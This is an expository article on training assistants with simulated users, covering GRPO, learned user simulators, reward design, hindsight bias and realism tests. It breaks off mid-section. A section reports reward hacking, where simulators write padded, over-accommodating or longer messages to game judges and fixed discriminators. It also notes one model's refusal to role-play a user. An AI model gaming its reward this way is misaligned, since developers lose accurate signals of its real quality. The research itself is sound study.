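# Simulated users and branching rollouts for producing graded multi-turn training dialogues

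## How a simulated conversation becomes training data

An AI assistant can learn from conversations with no human participants. One language model, the simulated user (or user simulator), writes the user's messages, and the assistant in training replies. Another language model, the judge, scores the conversation against a written list of criteria, the rubric. Developers then use the scores to train the assistant, either by reinforcement learning, which makes it more likely to do whatever earned a high score (the reward), or by simpler methods that select good conversations for it to imitate. Developers simulate users because a single training run can use a hundred thousand conversations, more than they could easily arrange with people, and because an assistant in the middle of training is not always ready for public use.

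Take a person with a cold who asks whether the antibiotics left over from an earlier illness will help. They will not, since viruses cause colds and antibiotics act on bacteria. Suppose the assistant says so. The person may accept this, may insist without offering any new evidence, or may report that a test for strep throat, a bacterial infection, has come back positive. A rubric for this conversation could have three criteria:

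1. In every case, the assistant's first answer is correct.
2. If the user only insists, the assistant holds to its answer.
3. If the user reports the positive test, the assistant changes its answer and refers the user to a prescriber. (The old pills may be the wrong drug, or too few.)

Criteria 2 and 3 are conditional: each applies only if the user makes the corresponding move, which causes some trouble in grading.

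### What a single prompt leaves out

Preference training usually scores a single turn, in which the developer supplies a prompt and the assistant replies. If the prompt contains only the opening question, this procedure can check only criterion 1. An assistant that abandons its answer at the first objection may give the same first reply as one that would keep its answer despite a contradictory laboratory result. Both would then receive the same score, so no amount of training on that prompt would favor one over the other.

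One way to put the objection into the prompt is to give the assistant a recorded conversation up to the user's latest message and score its next reply, but this has two problems. *Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) describes the first, called covariate shift. Another model wrote the assistant's earlier turns in the recording, so the assistant practises on situations that model created, but after release it faces situations created by its own replies. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) describes the second. An immediate score cannot credit a reply for later benefits, and almost all the benefit of a clarifying question comes later.

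Suh and colleagues found that training a small assistant on single replies can work as well as training it in conversation with simulated users. They trained one copy of the assistant on single replies from WildChat, a corpus of real people's chats with OpenAI's models, and trained the other copies in conversation with simulators. They then compared the copies on WildBench, a benchmark made from real users' tasks. The single-reply copy won 57 to 63 percent of its comparisons with copies trained on role-played simulators, which are ordinary chat models instructed to act as users. It was about even, at 49 percent, with the copy trained on a learned simulator, a model further trained on real users' messages.

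WildBench tests one reply to a fixed context, which is also what single-turn training covers. In whole conversations with five different simulated users, the copy trained with the learned simulator beat the single-turn copy with all five, by 0.9 to 2.2 points out of 100. Language models judged both comparisons. Training on recorded prompts evidently teaches a model a good deal about the next reply, including how to respond to an objection. It does not teach how a reply affects the rest of the conversation, and a simulated user adds that only if it behaves enough like a person.

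### The loop

In the same experiment, each conversation starts from a hidden intent, a short statement of what the user is after. Suh and colleagues had a language model write these intents by summarising real WildChat conversations. The intent is included in the simulated user's instructions but hidden from the assistant, much as real people seldom state their whole purpose in an opening message. For the antibiotics case, the intent might read, "You have a cold and would rather not see a doctor. If the assistant says no, you press the point without giving a new reason."

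The two models then take turns. The conversation stops when the simulated user emits a special end marker or after five user messages, a limit that covers 91 percent of WildChat conversations. Two judge models each read the transcript and the hidden intent, then give a whole-number score from 0 to 10. The reward is the average of the two scores. The judges need the intent because a reply can look helpful and still miss what the user wanted.

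The last step slightly updates the assistant, which then holds new conversations. The simulated user and the judges are not updated. Because each batch comes from the current assistant, the data are on-policy (the "policy" is the assistant's current way of responding to any given conversation). This largely removes the covariate shift between recorded and real conversations on the assistant's side. The shift remains on the user's side to the extent that the simulator differs from real people.

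The procedure takes a lot of computation. Each training step used 64 starting points and generated five conversations from each. A run of about 300 steps produced roughly 100,000 conversations and took three days on eight graphics processors. Only two of the processors trained the assistant, while two ran the simulated user and four ran the judges.

### The conversation as a decision process

The theory behind the loop, the Markov decision process, is older than language models. In a Markov decision process, an agent takes an action in some state, and the environment moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. Levin and colleagues first treated the choice of a dialogue system's next move this way in 1997, according to *A Survey on Recent Advances and Challenges in Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Kwan, Wang and colleagues, 2022).

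In the version that Gao and colleagues use, the state is the transcript. Write $u_t$ for the user's message at turn $t$ and $a_t$ for the assistant's reply. The state before the reply is

$$s_t = (u_1, a_1, u_2, a_2, \ldots, u_t).$$

The action is the complete reply $a_t$. The user then supplies a random transition, by producing a next message from some distribution $P$:

$$u_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = (s_t, a_t, u_{t+1}).$$

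All the randomness of the environment is in $P$. Replacing a person with a simulated user changes only $P$. Suh and colleagues attribute part of the gap between simulation and reality to role-played users being so predictable that $P$ becomes nearly deterministic, whereas people rephrase confusingly, skip steps and lose patience.

Strictly speaking, the state also includes the hidden intent, but the assistant sees only the transcript. The simpler notation still works if $P$ and the reward both denote averages over all the intents that fit the transcript so far.

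The return from turn $t$ is the total reward from that turn to the end. If turn $k$ earns $r_k$ and the conversation has $H$ turns, then

$$G_t = \sum_{k=t}^{H} \gamma^{\,k-t}\, r_k,$$

where the discount $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes early rewards count for more when it is below 1. With a single score $R$ at the end and no discounting, the return from every turn is simply $R$. The Q-value is the return to expect on average if the assistant gives reply $a$ to transcript $s$ and afterwards follows its policy $\pi$:

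$$Q^{\pi}(s, a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,G_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a,\ \text{then } \pi\,\right].$$

To illustrate with invented figures for the antibiotics case, suppose that after a correct first answer, 50 percent of simulated users accept it, 30 percent insist and 20 percent report the test. Let the score be the share of applicable criteria met. If the assistant gives way to anyone who objects, it fails criterion 2 whenever that criterion applies, and the Q-value of the correct first answer is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.85. If it never gives way, it fails criterion 3 instead, and the value is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90. If it gives way to evidence but not to insistence, it meets every applicable criterion, and the value is 1.

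The first reply is identical in all three cases. If the simulated users never report a test, the immovable assistant also scores 1, so training does not teach it to take account of what users say.

### From scores to a better assistant

A developer cannot compute a Q-value exactly and has to work from a handful of sampled conversations. Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, does this by comparing them with one another. The assistant holds $G$ conversations from the same starting point, the judge gives scores $R_1, \ldots, R_G$, and each conversation receives an advantage:

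$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}.$$

Scores of 9, 7, 7, 6 and 6 have a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of about 1.1, so the advantages are about 1.8, 0, 0, −0.9 and −0.9. The update raises the probability of what the assistant wrote in the first conversation and lowers it for the last two. PPO, an older algorithm, usually computes advantages using a second network that predicts the eventual reward from an unfinished text. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (DeepSeek-AI Team, 2025) explains that this network is typically about as large as the model being trained, and that predicting the reward is hard when it comes only at the end. GRPO doesn't use a second network to predict rewards. It keeps updates modest by capping how far one batch can move the probabilities and by penalizing drift from a reference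 model.

Only score differences within the group affect the reward-driven part of the update. If all five conversations earn the same score, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to that part. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) makes this point and notes that it holds however many of the attempts were wrong.

Score differences within a group should also come from the assistant. Suh and colleagues gave every conversation in a group the same persona, a description of the manner the simulated user adopts, because a conversation with an impatient user would otherwise score lower even if the assistant did equally well. Chance can still affect the scores if the intent leaves the user's second move open. One sampled user might insist while another produces a test result, and the two conversations would then be graded on different criteria.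 Sampling continuations from a shared prefix, the same conversation up to a chosen turn, makes the comparison more controlled.

A single advantage for a whole conversation pushes a good first answer and a bad second one in the same direction. In *UserRL*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried several ways of dividing credit among turns, in training environments that ranged from travel booking to persuasion. They found that the rule for scoring the whole conversation mattered more than how they divided credit among turns.

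Graded conversations are also used for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given text. The developer keeps the best conversations and discards the rest. *OpenSearch-VL* (2026) applies this kind of filtering at scale to a search agent, with no simulated user. A strong model made five attempts at each task, one judge discarded those with wrong answers, another discarded those with poor reasoning or tool use, and the remaining 36,592 became training data. Training on conversations must also skip the user's words, or the assistant will learn to produce them too. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) describes fine-tuning with this masking as preparation for GRPO against a frozen simulated user. Such preparation seems to help. Qian and colleagues found that assistants without it stopped improving early in reinforcement learning, while those with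 it more than doubled their scores in some environments.

A third use is the preference pair. The developer takes two replies to the same transcript, runs each conversation to its end, and marks the reply that led to the higher score as better. In the antibiotics case, one reply to the insistent user might hold firm and the other give in. Training then makes the better reply more probable relative to the worse. Gao and colleagues show that methods designed for single-turn pairs also work for conversations, provided the two continuations follow the same transcript. Fine-tuning on the best conversations makes no use of the failures. A plain preference pair does, but it records only which reply scored higher, while GRPO also uses the size of the difference.

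The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), the developer's own account of its language model, describes training on simulated dialogues in which users reveal a complicated goal piece by piece, and on simulated single tasks. Training on simulated data alone, without dedicated reinforcement learning, brought the model to 60 points on Tau²-Bench, a test of customer-service agents. The customers in that test are also simulated, so the score is not direct evidence of how the model performs with people.

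### From agendas to language models

Simulated users come from research on spoken dialogue systems, such as those that recommended restaurants aloud. A system that learns by trial and error has to see how users respond to moves that nobody has recorded. Li, Lipton and colleagues (2016) observe in *A User Simulator for Task-Completion Dialogues* that a fixed corpus cannot supply these responses. The earliest simulators predicted the user's next act from the system's last act alone. They contradicted themselves because they had no memory or goal.

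*Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System* (Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues, 2007) presented a simulator that fixed much of this. The simulated user has a goal and an agenda. The goal consists of constraints (a central bar that serves beer) and requests (its name, address and telephone number). The agenda is a stack of things still to say, with "goodbye" at the bottom, and the simulator takes one or more items from the top at each turn. If the system offers a wine bar and asks about the price range, the simulator adds a correction about the beer to the top of the stack, with the answer "cheap" beneath it. It gives the correction first and keeps the answer on the stack for later, so the agenda works as a simple kind of memory.

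Schatzmann and colleagues set the probabilities by hand, without any training data. They trained a dialogue system on 60,000 simulated conversations, awarding 20 points for success and deducting one point per turn. Forty people then held 160 conversations with the system, and 145 of these ended with a correct recommendation, although the speech recogniser got about 30 percent of the words wrong. The task was narrow and success was easy to define, but the study did test the system on people, and much of the later work has not. Suh and colleagues note that studies before theirs with language-model users typically tested an assistant on the same simulator that had trained it.

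*User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) argues that the agenda method is a probabilistic framework, although surveys often describe it as rule-based. The original method supports this, since even the number of items the simulated user takes from the stack is random.

Later simulators learned the user's behaviour from data. *A Sequence-to-Sequence Model for User Simulation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2016) replaced the stack with a neural network that took in the entire dialogue history and produced the user's next acts. In the same year, Li and colleagues, who had only 280 labelled dialogues about film tickets, kept an agenda for the decisions and used a network only to help with the wording. They warned that a system in training could easily learn to exploit flaws in a learned simulator, so that failed dialogues would be counted as successes.

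With language models, a paragraph of plain instructions can produce a simulated user who can talk about anything, so the hand-built acts and the labelled dialogues are no longer needed. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, orders these simulators from cooperative users with a clear task, through vague users, to emotional users with lasting personas. Language-model simulators also fail in new ways. *MIMESIS* (2026) tested assistants with several commercial models playing the user, and one of them, Claude Opus 5, refused to play the user in a persuasion exercise. The assistants scored zero on that exercise because of the refusal, not their own ability.

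## Building a simulated user

In the decision process above, the simulated user is the distribution $P$ that supplies the next user message. A developer who builds one has to settle what that distribution depends on. Write $h_t = (u_1, a_1, \ldots, u_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$ for the transcript before the user's turn $t$, and $c$ for private information that the assistant does not receive, such as a hidden intent or a persona. A simulated user is a model with parameters $\theta$ that draws each message from

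$$u_t \sim P_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t, c).$$

One possible draw is the end marker.

Unlike a simulated user, a script is a fixed list of messages that stays the same whatever the assistant says. A judge doesn't take part in the conversation. A model playing a fictional character succeeds if it stays true to the description, while a simulated user should also make the choices that real users make, and about as often. *TRACER* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compared real and simulated customer-service chats. In the real chats, 51 percent of users left their contact details. Three models designed for character role-play did so in only 10 to 26 percent of simulated chats, depending on the model, and general chat models did so in 6 to 80 percent.

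### Instructing a chat model to play the user

A role-played simulator needs only a prompt. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) includes one adapted from earlier studies. The prompt casts a chat model as a human user of an AI system with a stated intent. It describes users as people who make typos, neglect punctuation and dislike the effort of typing. The model is instructed to spread its information over several turns, without overdoing any of this, and to write the opening message.

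For every later turn, a program sends the model the transcript so far and prompts it to write the next message, or the end marker if it judges that the goal has been met. The program forwards only the message to the assistant.

This arrangement doesn't control how fast the simulated user reveals its intent. *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) divided the goals of real WildChat conversations into sub-goals and recorded which message conveyed each one. Real users conveyed 56 percent of their sub-goals in the first message. Two chat models with similar instructions, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, conveyed 70 to 77 percent. In the antibiotics case, a simulated user might mention the cold, the old pills and the wish to avoid a doctor in its first message, which leaves the assistant little to ask about.

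Role-played simulators also tend not to end conversations. Naous and colleagues compared when several models ended a conversation with when real people had ended it, using an F1 score, which penalizes both missed endings and false ones. On a scale of 0 to 100, GPT-4o scored 1 and the smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 15. GPT-4o-mini seldom stopped, but when it did, it was usually in the right place. Newer models varied in tests by Gul and colleagues, where DeepSeek-V4-Pro ended 22 percent of its conversations, GPT-5.6-Sol 50 percent and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B 91 percent.

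Naous and colleagues trace these habits to the training that makes a chat model helpful. Developers train assistants to write complete, well-organized and unambiguous text and to go along with the other party, but a user leads the conversation and has to be somewhat stubborn about the goal. Two tests show this conflict. In the first, the simulated user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant says it is unsure and asks the user for the answer, which a real user would not know. GPT-4o stayed in the user role only 39 percent of the time and otherwise tried to answer. In the second, the assistant cannot answer the user's question and proposes a different subject. GPT-4o kept to its original question 71 percent of the time. GPT-4o-mini scored 80 and 89 percent on the two tests, so a stronger assistant is not necessarily a better simulated user.

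More detailed instructions do not reliably help. In *Controllable User Simulation*, Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026) gave a chat model profiles of real users' habits of thought and had a judge rate how well messages fitted the profiles. The model's messages scored 0.90 out of 1, while the real users' messages scored 0.72. People are less consistent than their descriptions, and the model followed the descriptions too closely.

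### Training a model on the user's side of the conversation

A learned simulator gets its habits from real users' messages. Naous and colleagues built one, UserLM, in four steps:

1. They took 478,498 English conversations from WildChat and removed near-duplicates, which left 384,336. A single prompt template had accounted for 81,196 of the originals.
2. They had GPT-4o read each whole conversation and summarize the user's goal without the details. A simulator with no intent is hard to direct toward a task, and one with a fully detailed intent merely repeats it.
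3. They reversed the roles, so that the model predicts the user's messages instead of the assistant's. A conversation with $K$ user messages gives $K+1$ training examples, because the model also has to predict the end marker after the assistant's last reply.
4. They fine-tuned a language model on these examples.

The loss for one conversation is the negative log-likelihood of what the user did:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{K+1} \log P_\theta(u_t \mid h_t, c), \qquad u_{K+1} = \text{end marker}.$$

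Suppose a real person with a cold asked about leftover antibiotics, then objected to the answer, then reported a positive strep test and left. The model would learn to write the question from the intent alone, the objection from the intent and the first exchange, and the test report from the intent and both earlier exchanges. After the third reply, it would learn to predict the marker that ends the conversation. UserLM's F1 score for predicting endings was 64.

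Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token (a word or part of one), measures how well such a model predicts text from people it has not trained on. On a separate collection of real conversations, the larger, eight-billion-parameter version of UserLM had a perplexity of 7.4, equivalent to choosing among about seven equally likely tokens. The corresponding chat model had a perplexity of 36.

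The choice of starting model also affects how human the simulated user's writing seems. Naous and colleagues started from a base model, which is trained to continue text but not to act as an assistant. When they started from a chat model instead, the average score from Pangram, a detector of AI-written text, fell from 80 to 57, on a scale where real users' messages scored 90. The simulators trained from the chat model kept to their role and goal about as well as those trained from the base model, so training on user messages seems to remove an assistant's behaviour more easily than its style.

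Learned simulators have weaknesses of their own. To run UserLM on mathematics and programming tasks, Naous and colleagues had to block three overused opening words and discard messages that repeated earlier ones or ran over 25 words. They also disabled the end marker. Without these restrictions, UserLM often strays from its task or ends the conversation before it has explained its request. Gul and colleagues found that it conveyed only 64 percent of its sub-goals, while GPT-5.6-Sol conveyed 80 percent and several other role-played simulators conveyed about 85 percent.

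Training a simulator on more data can make its language less varied. In *DIAL*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned simulators on up to 160,000 sessions with a mental-health chatbot. The ratio of distinct words to all words was 0.48 in real users' sessions. It was 0.43 for the simulator trained on 40,000 sessions but only 0.38 for the one trained on 160,000, apparently because the latter had converged on the most common phrases.

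### Refining the simulator by reinforcement learning

Likelihood training exposes the simulator to covariate shift, because in use it continues conversations it began itself. The loss also doesn't measure whether the conversation as a whole conveys the intent. Reinforcement learning can address both problems, because it scores what the simulator itself writes. The roles in the loop are then reversed, so the simulator learns while the assistant stays fixed. Most of the following systems use GRPO after an initial round of fine-tuning.

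The difficulty is to define a reward for resembling a person. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, base theirs on Alan Turing's test, in which a machine passes if an evaluator cannot tell it from a human. The judge, a large language model, reads a user's earlier messages and two candidates for the next one, the real message and a simulated one. It gives a score $s$ from 1, if the real message seems far more likely to be the human one, to 7, if the simulated message does. The reward is

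$$r = \frac{\min(s, 5) - 1}{6}.$$

A score of 4, where the judge cannot decide, earns 0.5. Unlike a reward for similarity to the real message, this reward also gives credit for other things the person might plausibly have said.

Wang and colleagues tested the simulators by asking people which of two messages a real user had written, collecting 600 judgments for each simulator and dataset. In chats with AI assistants, participants chose the Turing-trained simulator's message over the real one 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a simulator trained on similarity and 49 percent for the fine-tuned model both started from. A perfect imitator would be chosen half the time, so the Turing-trained simulator's messages may match people's idea of a user more closely than real messages do. On Reddit discussions, the figures were 50, 52 and 41 percent respectively, and the Turing reward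 had no advantage over similarity. The test covered only single messages in recorded contexts, not whole simulated conversations.

A discriminator, a classifier trained to tell real conversations from simulated ones, can take the judge's place. Gul and colleagues used a small discriminator to train UserLM-2.0, with the reward

$$r = r_{\text{quality}} \times (r_{\text{coverage}} + r_{\text{naturalness}} + r_{\text{termination}}).$$

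Quality is 0 if the simulator copies its intent, repeats itself or starts acting as the assistant, and 1 otherwise. Coverage is the share of sub-goals conveyed. Naturalness is 1 if the discriminator rates the conversation as more likely real than not, and 0 otherwise. Termination adds 0.2 for ending after all the sub-goals have been conveyed and subtracts 0.2 for ending too early. A simulator that states everything in one unnatural opening message and then leaves scores 1 + 0 + 0.2 = 1.2. One that conveys four of five sub-goals naturally but leaves early scores 0.8 + 1 − 0.2 = 1.6.

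DIAL, the method of Zhu and colleagues, uses a discriminator to locate the individual messages that give a simulator away. After each user message, the discriminator estimates the probability $p_t$ that the session is real, and the message's reward is the change in the log-odds:

$$r_t = \log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} - \log\frac{p_{t-1}}{1-p_{t-1}}.$$

A message that lowers the probability from 0.5 to 0.2 has a reward of about −1.4. Zhu and colleagues sampled eight alternatives at the messages with the highest and lowest rewards and made preference pairs from the best and the worst. They trained the simulator on these pairs, then trained a new discriminator on its output and repeated the process. After three rounds, the ratio of distinct words recovered from 0.38 to 0.46. Two of the discriminators trained against the refined simulators were still right 74 and 76.5 percent of the time overall, although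 the abstract describes the discriminators' final accuracy as near-random. The accuracy of these two rose from close to guessing after one user message to 87 to 90 percent after 25.

A rubric makes the standard for judging a simulated user explicit. *MUSE* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a Chinese-language simulator whose messages are each scored 0, 0.5 or 1 by a trained reward model for how human they sound, how well they fit the user's profile and whether they follow from the conversation. The reward model first learns to reproduce experts' reasons and scores, then trains by reinforcement learning with reward $1 - |\hat{s} - s^*|$, where $\hat{s}$ is its score and $s^*$ is the expert's, so a near miss gets partial credit. The simulator's reward is the average over its messages. *UserLM-R1* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies a rubric to a simulator that writes out its reasoning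 before each message and updates levels of trust, emotion, patience and participation during the conversation. This rubric also covers whether each message carries out the plan in the reasoning.

Such rubrics score the quality of behaviour but not how often it occurs. Chen and colleagues instead compare each simulated conversation with a real one that began in the same way. The simulator outputs a numerical level of intent at every turn, and it receives reward when its final level matches the real user's and when its levels rise and fall in a similar pattern. The comparison stretches or compresses the two sequences to align them, so the simulator loses little reward if its user takes an extra turn to reach the same decision.

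### How simulators game their rewards

A simulator is as likely as an assistant to learn whatever earns a high score in training. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a small model to predict the next line in everyday conversations between two people. A judge scored each prediction out of 2 for how well it matched the real line in meaning and completeness. Over 1,000 steps, the score rose to about 1.4, or about 1.8 if the model reasoned before answering. But the average log-probability the model assigned to the real lines fell from −3.6 to −4.4, and to −10.2 with reasoning. The model had learned to write long, over-accommodating replies that covered everything the judge might reward.

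Log-probability favors models trained to maximize it, so the human test is stronger evidence. Two annotators compared 100 lines from each model with the real ones and never preferred a line from either judge-trained model. They preferred the original model's lines 37 percent of the time. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 47 percent, and training that rewarded reasoning only for making the real line more probable raised it to 50 percent.

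Gul and colleagues saw a discriminator fail in a similar way. When they kept it fixed after training it once, the simulator maximized the naturalness reward within 75 steps by writing much longer messages and taking fewer turns. They therefore retrained the discriminator every 25 steps. Half of its new training data came from the latest 25 steps, so that it would detect the simulator's current ways of exploiting the reward, and half came from earlier steps, so that it would still detect the old ones.

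A simulator with the full list of sub-goals could also game the coverage score, earning a perfect one by paraphrasing the list. To prevent this, the simulator receives only a more abstract intent, while the judge that scores coverage receives the list.

The following comparison from Gul and colleagues varies only the naturalness reward. A conversation passes as natural if at least one of three detectors rates it more human than not. A valid conversation must also convey at least 80 percent of the sub-goals, end properly, and avoid the basic quality failures.

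| Naturalness reward | Pass as natural | Valid |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.0% | 20.7% |
| Rating by a language-model judge | 14.0% | 10.5% |
| Judge's comparison with a real conversation | 24.5% | 7.0% |
| Fixed discriminator | 11.3% | 7.8% |
| Discriminator retrained every 25 steps | 71.8% | 46.2% |

A poor reward for naturalness was thus worse than none. The best simulator from earlier work produced valid conversations only 14 percent of the time. Retraining made a large difference but did not eliminate gaming. Gul and colleagues trained the strictest of the three detectors afresh against each finished simulator. On average, it gave conversations from the fine-tuned starting model a 25 percent chance of being real, and conversations from UserLM-2.0 only 9 percent. Reinforcement learning had made the simulator easier for a detector trained on it to recognize.

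These results seem to conflict with those of Wang and colleagues, whose simulator learned from a language-model judge and did well with people. But the experiments differed. Wang and colleagues scored single messages against the same person's earlier writing. Because they had seen gaming in preliminary runs, they also used a penalty for unusual length and the cap at 5 in the formula above, which removes any benefit from seeming more human than the real person. They still warn that a simulator could exploit the judge's blind spots. Contrary to Gandhi and colleagues, they found that log-probability training did worse than either of their judge-based rewards, but their version of it left out the part of the original objective that directly trains the model to produce the real reply, so the comparison does not settle which approach is better.

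Other safeguards rest on less evidence. Chen and colleagues reduce the reward when a simulated user's intent hardly changes, since a simulator can roughly match how intent develops in many real conversations just by keeping it nearly constant. Zhu and colleagues argue that DIAL prevents gaming because each round trains on a fixed set of preference pairs instead of continuously optimizing a score, but they did not test this. *OdysSim* (2026) tracks message length and a rate of reward hacking throughout the simulator's training.

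### Hindsight in the private information

A learned simulator needs private information for each of its training conversations. Developers usually extract it from the finished conversation, so it can include goals that the person formed only partway through. In one worked example that Naous and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a person asks whether an allergy drug causes weight gain, then whether antihistamines in general do, and then how much weight they could lose by cutting out sugar for 40 days. In the summary, the user wants information about weight-loss strategies and the effects of drugs on weight. A simulator trained on this example receives the weight-loss goal before its first message, although the person may have thought of it only after reading the assistant's replies.

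Tennenholtz and colleagues call this look-ahead bias and show how it can hide an assistant's improvement. Suppose a shopping assistant recommends one of two items. Customers buy item 1 with probability 0.8 and item 0 with probability 0.2. In the recorded data, the assistant recommended each item half the time, so half the conversations ended in a purchase. A developer labels each conversation "buys" or "does not buy" and trains a simulator on the labels. The simulator learns that a user labelled "buys" always buys, whichever item the assistant recommends.

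Now a better assistant recommends item 1 every time. Real customers would buy 80 percent of the time, but the developer still draws the labels in their old proportions, and the simulated customers buy 50 percent of the time. In general, for a conversation $\tau$ and a label $z$ assigned after the fact,

$$\frac{P_{\text{sim}}(\tau)}{P(\tau)} = \mathbb{E}_{z \mid \tau}\left[\prod_t \frac{P_b(z \mid h_t, u_t)}{P_b(z \mid h_t, u_t, a_t)}\right],$$

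where $P_b$ denotes probabilities under the recorded assistant. Each factor compares how likely the label was before and after the assistant's reply. For a purchase of item 1 the ratio is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, which reduces the true 0.8 to 0.5. The ratio is 1 if the assistant's replies have no bearing on the label. Tennenholtz and colleagues were concerned with testing assistants, but the consequence for training is worse. Both recommendations would earn the same average reward from this simulator, so training would not favour the better one.

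They then looked for the bias in simulators trained on WildChat. One simulator received a "scenario", a summary of how the whole conversation went. Another had no private information. A third described the user's current state (mood, mental effort and immediate aim) before writing each message.

| Source of user messages | User turns | Highly detailed requests | Gradual refinement of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
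| Real users | 4.3 | 11.5% | 48.4% |
| No private information | 3.6 | 11.3% | 32.3% |
| Scenario from the whole conversation | 7.4 | 24.5% | 28.7% |
| State generated turn by turn | 4.8 | 21.1% | 30.2% |

The scenario made conversations much longer and doubled the share of highly detailed requests, as if the simulated users were working through a list of required events. When Tennenholtz and colleagues gave scenarios to a chat model and told it to keep to about four turns, it did, but 38 percent of its requests were still highly detailed.

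Turn-by-turn states brought the length close to normal. Tennenholtz and colleagues write that these states also resolve the change in how users behave, but their figures show only a slight improvement in detail and refinement. Hindsight cannot explain all of the missing refinement, because the simulator with no private information also refined its requests too rarely.

The distortion grows when the assistant differs from the recorded one, as an assistant in training will. In a second experiment, people shopped for shoes with assistants of different styles. Tennenholtz and colleagues trained simulators on conversations with nine of the assistants and tested them with four others. With a very terse assistant, real shoppers wrote 12 words per message, while a simulator with a whole-conversation label wrote 25. Across the four new assistants, the variance in how much this simulator's users wrote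 was 1.8 times that of real shoppers in two-turn conversations and 7.2 times in conversations of six turns or more. This is consistent with a theorem in the same paper that the variance of the simulator's error can grow geometrically with the number of turns.

Tennenholtz and colleagues propose three remedies, each with a cost:

- **Use only facts that were settled before the conversation.** "Has little patience" is acceptable, while "ends up frustrated" is not. The developer can no longer guarantee that frustration will occur, since a good assistant may prevent it. The simulator may also follow such traits loosely. When trained on profiles of users' habits of thought, it matched them with a score of 0.56, below the real users' 0.72.
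- **Generate the user's state at each turn** from the transcript up to that point. This gives up control over the outcome as well, although a starting mood and a rule for how the mood responds to the assistant can restore some of it.
- **Tell the simulator about the assistant** by including the assistant's instructions or a description of its style. This keeps whole-conversation labels usable. Combined with turn-by-turn states, it brought messages to the terse assistant back to 12 words and kept the variance within 7 percent of the human figure. In reinforcement learning, though, an assistant's behaviour changes while its instructions stay the same, so the description would soon be out of date.

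By this standard, several of the simulators above risk using hindsight. Liu and colleagues build each MUSE profile by simulating a conversation, comparing it with the complete real one and revising the profile to reduce the differences. These revisions can bring later events into the profile. Chen and colleagues attach an intent level to every turn, but the model that assigned those levels had read the full dialogue, so a label for turn 2 can reflect what happened at turn 10.

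Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by taking the private information from the same person's earlier conversations, which they keep separate from the one the simulator has to continue. This requires a dataset that links conversations to individual users. WildChat could roughly serve this purpose because Naous and colleagues used scrambled IP addresses to group its conversations by user, though only so that no one appeared in both the training and test data.

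## Realism and how it is measured

A simulated user can be realistic in three senses. It is *plausible* if a reader who sees one of its messages cannot tell it from one written by a person. It is *representative* if its messages vary across many conversations in the way real users' messages do. It is *useful* if an assistant trained on it does well with people. Each can hold without the other two.

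Suppose the simulated user in the antibiotics case always copies one real person's objection, typos included. The message looks human because a human wrote it, but the simulator isn't representative because its users never accept the answer or report a strep test. As a result, an assistant trained on it learns never to change its answer.

Another simulator might ignore the assistant and draw at random from real users' second messages, so that acceptances, objections and test results come up in the right proportions. Some of its users would thank the assistant for advice it never gave, and a reader would notice. The assistant also couldn't learn that a clearer explanation prevents objections, because nothing it said would affect the user's reply.

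Some simulators have been useful for training without being realistic. The agenda-based simulator of Schatzmann and colleagues used hand-set probabilities and exchanged coded acts instead of sentences, yet the system trained with it did well with people. More recently, Suh and colleagues built a learned simulator. Few of its conversations were valid by the standard of Gul and colleagues, but people preferred the assistant trained with it.

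### Passing for human

Researchers usually test plausibility by showing people a real and a simulated conversation and asking which is real. Chen and colleagues did this with 500 customer-service sessions, matching each pair on the user's profile. Annotators picked out the real customer over 98 percent of the time when a general chat model played the other. They were right 61.8 percent of the time against a simulator fine-tuned on real chats, and 49.5 percent of the time, no better than guessing, after that simulator was trained further with reinforcement learning.

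*SWE-Together* (2026) reports a similar result for coding sessions. Four annotators made 312 judgments and mistook the simulated user for the real one 46 percent of the time. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 40.5 to 51.6 percent, so the annotators may have been guessing or slightly able to tell the two apart.

Tests that show annotators one pair of conversations at a time cannot detect whether simulated users do something too often or too rarely. About half of the real customers in Chen and colleagues' data left their contact details. If every simulated customer did so, each conversation could still look natural by itself.

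Language models are doubtful substitutes for the annotators. In *Intent Speaks Louder* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a judge model rated the authenticity of simulated messages without seeing the real user's messages. It gave GPT-4o's messages 89.7 out of 100 and UserLM's 50.1, even though UserLM's were closer in style to the real messages, scoring 0.248 on a similarity measure against GPT-4o's 0.141. UserLM may have been at a disadvantage because its prompt included six worked examples and it had been trained without any, but that would not explain why the judge rated the less similar style as more authentic.

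### Doing what people do, when they do it

*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) separates how customers write from what they decide. Let $\Phi$ classify a message by the customer's state of decision, such as hesitating or ready to buy. A simulator has decision fidelity if, after the same history $h$, its message $\hat{u}$ and the real message $u$ have the same distribution of states:

$$\Phi(\hat{u} \mid h) \stackrel{d}{=} \Phi(u \mid h).$$

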